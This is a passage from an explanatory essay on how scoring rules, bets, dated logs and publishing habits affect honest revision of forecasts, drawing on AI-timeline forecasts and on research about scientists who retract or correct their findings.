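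They attribute it to impatience, partly because the error reversed on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But people who expect change too soon would also make that reversed error. The impatience would also have to be extreme. Someone who believes 70% would do best to report 79% only if they valued points for an early yes about 60% more than the same points at the deadline, and half of these forecasts looked ahead less than four months. Impatience may contribute, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

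### Paying for each change

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a rule that rewards revisions. A sponsor publishes a starting forecast, and anyone may replace the current number with their own. Once the outcome is known, each person who changed the forecast receives the score of their new number minus the score of the number it replaced.

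With logarithmic scoring, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Someone who moves the forecast from 30% to 80% receives the change in score, which is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, if the event happens and ln(0.2/0.7), or about −1.25, if it doesn't. If they believe the event is 80% likely, their expected gain is 0.8 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.53.

| New forecast (old one 30%) | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain at a belief of 80% |
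|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | +0.61 | −0.44 | +0.40 |
| 80% | +0.98 | −1.25 | +0.53 |
| 95% | +1.15 | −2.64 | +0.39 |

A cautious forecaster who stops at 55% risks losing the remaining 0.14 of expected gain to someone quicker who believes 80%. Forecasters also earn as much for correcting their own stale forecasts as for correcting a stranger's.

The sponsor can afford this because the intermediate scores cancel. If three people move the forecast from 30% to 55%, then to 40%, then to 80%, the sponsor owes only the difference between the scores of 80% and 30%. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor owes at most ln 2 (about 0.69) units in total, however many people take part. According to *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, the expected profit from learning a fact under this rule is proportional to how much the fact reduces uncertainty about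 the outcome, so a revision that adds no information earns nothing on average.

It matters that the sponsor chooses the starting number. If a website instead paid people for improving on their own first forecast, someone who believes 30% could publish 1% on Monday and 30% on Tuesday. Their expected payment would be 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.01) + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.99), or about 0.78. That is more than an honest forecaster expects for moving from 30% to 80%, even though the person who published 1% learned nothing between Monday and Tuesday.

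If the starting forecast is fixed at 50%, a forecaster gains nothing extra by first posting a false forecast and then correcting it. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects to lose 0.70 by moving the forecast from 50% to 1%, then gain 0.78 by moving it back up to 30%. The net gain of 0.08 is the same as for moving straight from 50% to 30%. On a public market, somebody else would probably make the profitable correction first.

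Hanson's rule guarantees honesty only from people who don't plan for their own later forecasts. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives a case where an expert does better by keeping quiet at first. The expert receives private clues about some quantity on Sunday and Tuesday, and everyone sees a public clue on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so averaging a high clue and a low one gives the exact answer. If the expert reveals Sunday's clue, there is a 50% chance that everyone will know the answer on Monday. If the expert waits until Tuesday, there is a 75% chance that the three clues include a high one and a low one, and the expert alone can then collect the large reward for the exact answer.

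Ban's remedy is to pay forecasters less for later moves. If the payment falls steeply enough, they do best by reporting each piece of evidence as it arrives, unless their clues are perfectly correlated, as they are in the example. Forecasters also earn less for reporting news that arrives late, but they still do better by reporting it than by staying silent.

### Where scores fail

All these rules assume that forecasters want the highest expected score on the questions they are asked, but in practice forecasters choose their questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should avoid every question whose true chance lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that chance exactly. A perfect forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, which would make their average worse. A critic who wants to look accurate can therefore forecast only near-certainties,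 or avoid being scored at all by not joining a contest.

Adding up scores relative to the crowd removes the reason to avoid hard questions, but people can then gain by copying the crowd's number on subjects they know nothing about. They seldom come back to update these forecasts, so the crowd's forecast responds more slowly to news. Metaculus hides the crowd's number at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying. Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their revisions, because rivals can use the evidence. One of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters reported commenting less after "realizing that it's better for me not to share".

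A score also needs an agreed outcome. Good Judgment Open may clarify or cancel a question when the result is in dispute, and cancelling it removes the reward for everyone who revised promptly. Milestones for AI are especially hard to judge. The "automated coder" milestone depends on whether a company would give up its software engineers or its AI first, but no company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to guess. If forecasters then switch to a new milestone, a scorer has to keep the old question open, or the switch will erase their record on it.

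When a question takes decades to settle, rewards are too distant to affect behaviour, and some outcomes would make any reward worthless. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an adviser who forecasts whether a firm will go bankrupt and gets paid only at the end of the quarter. The firm can't pay if it fails, so the adviser does best financially by saying that the risk is zero. Forecasters of a global catastrophe have the same incentive.

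Researchers have tried to get round this by scoring people against each other. Under reciprocal scoring, a group earns more the closer its median forecast is to another group's. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 people in which participants who had to predict superforecasters' forecasts were more accurate than those who had no incentive to be accurate. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) extends the idea to markets. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods, found the evidence for them limited and generally weak, and couldn't yet recommend them for practical use. They also seem badly suited to rewarding early revision, because a forecaster who learns something the others don't know may earn more by giving the forecast the others will probably give.

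Even a perfect scoring rule does little if the audience ignores the scores. Suppose a forecaster's belief has moved from 30% to 80%, and they mind the squared size of the public change as much as their Brier score. Their best report is then 55%, halfway between the old number and the honest one. If the score matters nine times as much to them as the change, their best report is 75%. So a platform can change what people report there, while the same people keep shading their numbers toward their old forecasts in newspapers and on podcasts.

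Audiences also score forecasters informally, and their scoring isn't proper. Hoga and Lehmann write that people look back at forecasts mainly after a financial crisis or a pandemic, which makes those who always predict disaster seem more accurate than skilled forecasters. They also note that a pundit whose prediction quickly comes true gains a reputation at once, without any formal scoring.

### Bets and nearer dates

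Bets put a forecaster's money at risk, which an audience can understand without knowing how scoring rules work. Bets on an exchange also reward revision, because the forecaster can trade out of them. Suppose a forecaster has sold for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge opens, and now believes there is an 80% chance that it will. They should buy the ticket back at any price below $80, even though paying more than $30 makes a loss certain. A private bet with no way out doesn't reward revision. Daniel Litt announced that he expected to lose his bet on AI and mathematics, but this didn't reduce what he would owe.

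A further problem, noted in *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, is that profit discourages forecasting on long-term questions. If savings earn 5% a year, $100 in twenty years is worth about $38 today, so someone who is 80% sure of winning that $100 should pay only about $30 for the bet. A reader who took that price as a probability would think the buyer saw a 30% chance of winning. An exchange can correct this by paying interest on the money it holds. For bets on catastrophe, the pessimist must instead receive money now and repay a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date. That works only if the optimist trusts that the pessimist will have the money to repay.

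Questions about fixed, nearer dates avoid some of these difficulties. A platform can ask whether an automated coder will exist on 1 January 2028, on 1 January 2029 and so on, rather than when one will arrive. It would give no points for each question until its date. Hoga and Lehmann think fixed dates are the best remedy for impatience in most fields, though a few dates carry less information than a full distribution. A forecaster whose median moves by a year would have to change several of these probabilities, and some of the scores would arrive long before the last date.

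Forecasters can also be scored on signs that should appear along the way, such as the speed-up that surprised the *AI 2027* team in November 2026. Even the team's most aggressive model-based forecast gave it a chance of under 4%. If METR's figures are right, that forecast received a Brier score of at least 0.92 within three months, years before anyone could have graded a date for superintelligence. A scorer would have had to agree in advance to accept METR's figures.

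Near-term scores measure only the accuracy of a forecast's near-term claims. Someone could predict every test result and revenue figure for 2027 correctly and still be wrong about the later step that Tadepalli doubted, from automated AI research to expertise in every other field.

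## Publishing and discussion practices that make revision easier

Most public forecasts never enter a scored contest. People publish them on blogs and podcasts, where audiences judge them by impression. Several writers have proposed habits that might reduce the penalty for honest revision in that setting. Researchers have tested few of these habits, so the case for most of them rests on argument.

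### Christiano's three remedies

Christiano suggested three remedies for forecasters like Bob, who announced a 70% chance of a recession while believing 50%. Mowshowitz objected to all three.

One remedy is for readers to judge forecasters only by their final answers, ignoring changes of mind. In the earlier model of 200 forecasters, someone with conflicting evidence would then expect a rating of 45% whether they revised or stood firm, so the two-point incentive to keep quiet would disappear. But readers could no longer tell forecasters who were right both times from those who had switched to the right answer.

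Mowshowitz complained that ignoring changes to a forecast throws away vital information. He also thought it unrealistic, because even if some people ignored the changes, others would still punish the forecaster for them. Judging only final forecasts would also give too much credit to a pundit who switches to the winning side on the last evening. Average daily scores avoid that problem, but they require a platform to calculate them.

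Christiano also considered having people predict each other's changes of mind. These predictions could be scored sooner, because Bob's later opinions arrive long before the recession does. Alice could say in January that Bob will have come down to 50% by June, and get credit if he has. Mowshowitz called the idea convoluted and unnatural, and pointed out that Christiano himself had said it "literally wouldn't work". It could fail because Bob decides what he announces in June, so he can make Alice look foolish by staying at 75%. Rewarding such predictions also gives people a reason to study one another instead of the economy.

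The remaining remedy is to openly criticise slow updating, but Christiano had doubts about this one too. If people already think less of anyone who drops from 75% to 50%, and also criticise a drop to 70% as too small, Bob's safest choice is to stay at 75%.

Sluggish updating is also hard to spot. In Christiano's example, if an event is coming, there is a 1% chance each day of a visible sign. Each day without a sign lowers the odds by 1%, so they halve about every 70 days. A forecaster who starts at 50% and sees no sign should say about 33% after 70 days and 20% after 140. To an observer, that record of small steps in one direction looks just like Bob's.

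Mowshowitz added that disapproval could make listeners lose information they already have. People who know Bob's habit can hear "70%" and guess that he means about 50%. Once they start punishing small steps, he has a reason to disguise his beliefs in a new way they haven't learned to decode. Mowshowitz thought it better to convince Bob that honest revisions will earn rewards, or to give him a stake in the accuracy of the group's forecasts, though he doubted that large groups could offer big enough stakes.

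Disapproval seems the most likely of the three to do harm, because it punishes honest forecasters whose evidence arrives slowly. Ignoring changes is reasonable when enough questions have been settled to judge forecasters by those instead.

### Credit for explained reasoning

A forecaster who had worked with both Good Judgment and Metaculus replied to Mowshowitz with another proposal, to give people credit for their reasoning as well as their accuracy. Someone with mediocre calibration who shares good evidence can improve everybody's forecasts, and may help a group more than an excellent forecaster who explains nothing.

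This would put pressure on Bob. Suppose Alice says she moved to 50% because factory orders have collapsed. If Bob wants credit for 70%, he has to explain why the orders matter less than she thinks. If he accepts her evidence, he will struggle to justify moving by only five points.

Mowshowitz agreed that explanations were part of the solution, but warned that they are dangerous in a hostile setting because each stated reason gives critics something else to attack. The history of *AI 2027* supports both points. titotal could find errors in the timelines model only because the team had published it. The team faced criticism that someone with an unexplained hunch would have avoided, and its model improved as a result.

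The forecaster who made the proposal replied that audiences should give pundits no credit for unexplained forecasts, or even mark them down, unless they are demonstrably more accurate than the crowd. People could still rely on intuition if they said so.

Asking forecasters to explain their revisions favours people who argue well, and a persuasive explanation can accompany an inaccurate forecast. It also lets a forecaster who has changed their mind delay saying so until a striking report comes out that they can cite. Explanations therefore work best alongside a record of what the forecaster said before the report.

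### Showing forecasters a colleague's opinion

Forecasting teams also have to decide what their members see before they revise. Lukyanov modelled two forecasters who each answer a yes-or-no question, receive fresh evidence and answer again. Before the final answers, an organiser may show one forecaster the other's first answer. A client sees all four answers and acts on them. Once the outcome is known, the market judges each forecaster's ability, and their pay depends on that judgement.

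In Lukyanov's main example, 40% of forecasters are skilled. Their first piece of evidence is right 82.5% of the time and their second 95%. For the rest, the figures are 55% and 62.5%. Suppose a less skilled forecaster's second piece of evidence contradicts her first. Her own evidence then gives her first answer a 42% chance of being right. If she hears that a colleague agreed with that answer, the chance rises to 59%.

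The forecaster's first answer is now the better choice, and repeating it could also earn her a reputation for consistency. In this situation, less skilled forecasters repeat their first answer more than half the time, compared with less than a quarter of the time when nobody ever sees a colleague's answer.

Each of them is behaving sensibly, but the client is worse off. The client will see the colleague's answer anyway, so a forecaster who defers to it adds nothing. Her new evidence was the one thing the client didn't have, and the client can't see it in her final answer.

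Lukyanov's solution is to show her some agreements and no disagreements. In the example, the organiser announces in advance that the forecaster will be told of 71% of agreements, chosen at random. If she then hears nothing, there is about a three in four chance that her colleague disagreed, which is just enough doubt to make her follow her new evidence. Revealing more agreements would make more forecasters stick to their first answers with no added benefit, because those who hear nothing already revise. Revealing disagreements would make silence more reassuring, so forecasters who heard nothing would be less willing to revise.

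The scheme raises the share of correct decisions by the client only slightly, to 79.2% from the 78.9% achieved when the forecaster always sees her colleague's first answer. That is about three more correct decisions per thousand, so if each mistake costs £10,000, the client should pay no more than about £30 per decision for the scheme. Compared with never showing her the answer, the scheme adds more than ten correct decisions per thousand, but always showing it would achieve most of that gain.

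The direction of the result depends on the circumstances. The client does better when forecasters see nothing than under the selective rule if missing an event does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, or if forecasters care only about being right and not about their reputations.

The model also assumes that forecasters know how able they are, that their first answers are honest and that their evidence is independent. Two people who use the same faulty data will often agree, but their agreement means little. The client must be able to wait for the full set of answers, and the organiser must keep quiet about a disagreement even when it looks alarming. If forecasters expect exceptions, they will interpret silence differently.

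An organiser who wanted a particular answer could abuse the scheme by confirming only the forecasts that suited them. Lukyanov suggests announcing the rule before assigning the question, preserving the original answers and letting the client check every message against them afterwards. With two colleagues, the organiser can also do without the random draw by sending a confirmation only when both agree. The scheme would not work for people who publish AI timelines, because they read one another's forecasts. A team could use it before publishing, when its members may also find it easier to back down because fewer people are watching.

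### Schedules, logs and evidence named beforehand

A simpler option for forecasters who publish under their own names is to promise an update every quarter, whether or not anything has changed. Readers then see the quarters in which the forecast barely moved, whereas they would see only large revisions if the forecaster published only when the number had moved by at least ten points. A schedule also makes it harder for the forecaster to hold back a change until there is a good excuse for it. The AI Futures Project has kept up quarterly updates through revisions in both directions, though its experience can't show whether the schedule softened the reaction.

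Scheduled updates can delay important news. An engineer who learns in April that a bridge will open late shouldn't wait until the July update to tell the ferry company. Forecasters can avoid this by saying in advance how large a change will trigger an early update. They can also misuse a schedule by hiding a large revision in a routine report, so each update should begin with whatever has changed most. It can end with the date of the next update and a general warning that forecasts will change, like the warning that helped officials who changed their health advice.

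A dated log keeps every forecast in one place and repeats the same statistic each time. The bridge engineer's log might look like this:

| Date of entry | Chance of opening by end of year 3 | Median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 60% | Year 3 | First forecast |
| Start of year 2 | 47% | Year 4 | Year 1 passed with no opening |
| March, year 2 | 56% | Year 3 | Steel arrived two months early |
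| June, year 2 | 45% | Year 4 | Corrected an error in the spreadsheet |

A reporter who saw only the medians might write that the engineer can't decide between year 3 and year 4. The probabilities show that every change was modest, and the last column shows that only one was due to the engineer's error. The correction has its own row, and the mistaken 56% remains in its original row.

If the engineer logs the mode, median and mean, they can later point to whichever looks best, so they should choose the main statistic at the start. If they redefine "open", they should forecast under both definitions for a while, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from the definition. An outside archive makes the log more credible, since someone like Bob would prefer that nobody could reconstruct his past statements.

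Hostile readers can search a log for misses, which hurts the people who keep one. Voss's mistake about Kokotajlo also shows that a public record does little for readers who don't consult it. Still, a forecaster accused of a seven-year revision can use the log to show quickly that the change was two and a half years.

Forecasters can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The engineer who gave a 30% chance of opening this year could have added that the chance would rise to 60% if the bridge passes its June inspection and fall to 10% if it fails. Critics would then find it harder to call a drop to 10% after a failed inspection flip-flopping, because the engineer had announced it beforehand. Readers could also check that the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chances of passing and failing, average to the current 30%.

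People who say in advance what evidence would change their forecast may still not act on it. When events went against Tetlock's experts, they changed their views less than they had said they should. Tetlock could notice this because he had their earlier statements to compare.

The easiest way to abuse this practice is to choose a test that will almost certainly never count against the forecast. An engineer who promises to reconsider if the bridge collapses has risked very little. Readers should therefore ask how likely the forecaster thinks the evidence is, as well as how much it would change the forecast. Forecasters also need room to respond to surprises. If the bridge fails its inspection only because the inspector lost the paperwork, the engineer would be wrong to move to the published 10%, but should explain why.

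### What happens to scientists who correct themselves

Scientists leave better records of self-correction than forecasters do. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to write about their own published findings that they no longer trusted. Contributors had to have lost confidence in the main result, mostly because of problems with the theory or methods, and had to take responsibility for the errors.

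The project received 13 statements. Julia Strand had discovered that the effect she reported was produced by a timer that added a delay in one condition of her experiment. Christopher Chabris admitted that his team had tried several rules for removing outlying results from a study of chess masters and had chosen an uncommon one that supported their hypothesis. Public comment on the project was overwhelmingly positive.

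Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but only 17% of those cases were on the public record. The others could give several reasons for their silence:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
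| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to say it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

The most common reason scientists gave for not disclosing doubts about a finding was that they had no standard way to announce that it had become somewhat less likely. A forecaster can do this by lowering a probability from 80% to 60%. Worry about reputation was the least common reason, although people may be reluctant to admit to it even anonymously. The researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not apply to scientists in general.

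Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, measured how a journal's retraction (formal withdrawal) of a paper affects citations to its authors' earlier, unretracted work. Their sample covered 667 retractions, 1,737 authors with a single retraction each, and about 45,000 earlier papers. They compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had received almost the same number of citations until the retraction.

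When a paper was retracted and its authors hadn't reported the error themselves, yearly citations to their earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. When they had reported it, their earlier papers had no statistically significant loss of citations. The retracted paper lost more than 80% of its citations either way, so self-reporting seems to have protected only the authors' other work.

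That result is encouraging, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocent. Few authors report their own errors, so those who do may also be unusual. Self-reported cases made up 22% of the retractions in Lu and colleagues' data. *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* found that only 16% of the retractions classed as errors between 2010 and 2021 were self-retractions for honest mistakes.

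The cause of a retraction seems to matter. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared 376 American medical researchers who had a retraction with 759 who had published in the same journals and had none. To avoid confusing a loss of reputation with the decline of a research topic, they counted only citations to the researchers' earlier work in other subfields. These fell by 10% on average, but by almost 20% in clear cases of misconduct. They fell more for eminent scientists than for less eminent ones after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. Some of the apparent benefit of self-reporting may therefore come from the mistake having been honest, rather than from reporting it.

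*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with similar authors who didn't. Those with a retraction stopped publishing earlier, and the gap was wider when the retraction attracted more attention online. Authors who were new to publishing were especially likely to leave. The study can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the offence's seriousness, since worse offences attract more attention, but it suggests that a junior forecaster whose revision goes viral may have more to lose than Kokotajlo did.

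Retractions are a harsher test than forecast revisions because a retraction means that a paper was defective when published, whereas a revised forecast may have been sound when it was made. Retractions are also rare, at about one in ten thousand papers, so each one gives readers more information. Azoulay and colleagues illustrate their model with unreliable scientists who have retractions four times as often as reliable ones. At that rate, one retraction lowers the chance that an author is reliable from 50% to 20%. In the model of 200 forecasters, a revision lowered the chance that a forecaster was skilled only from 50% to 40%, because skilled forecasters often revise too. Citations are also only a rough guide to how far other scientists trust a paper's authors, because they measure how much those scientists use the paper.

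Strand's case is closer to a forecast revision. The journal let her publish a corrected article and linked the original to it. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that more journals could let authors update their articles and archive the earlier versions, which would give scientists something like a dated log.

They also give an example of why the link matters. In 2018, a German weekly newspaper reported a finding that people with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to be managers, years after its authors had helped to overturn it. The journalist hadn't known this, and she published a correction within a month of being told.

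### How to read a revised forecast

Journalists and readers can do some of this work themselves with four quick checks. The first would have prevented the false reports that Kokotajlo had moved his date from 2027 to 2034.

1. Compare like with like. Both figures should come from the same person and give the same statistic for the same milestone, under the same conditions. If the old article printed the most likely year, ask for the most likely year now.
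2. Ask what changed. The forecaster may have new evidence, a corrected mistake, a different method or a different definition, or time may simply have passed. If there are several causes, ask roughly how far each one moved the number.
3. Check whether the evidence was available earlier. A forecaster who cites last week's report has reacted promptly. One who cites last year's should explain the delay, as Mowshowitz thought many people should have done in November 2026. But evidence that looks decisive now may have been hard to find or interpret at the time.
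4. Judge the whole record. Look for revisions in the other direction, and for forecasts on questions that have since been settled. If only a handful have been, they can't show much about the forecaster's skill. Critics should face the same check, since someone who has never published a forecast has no misses to find and no successes either.
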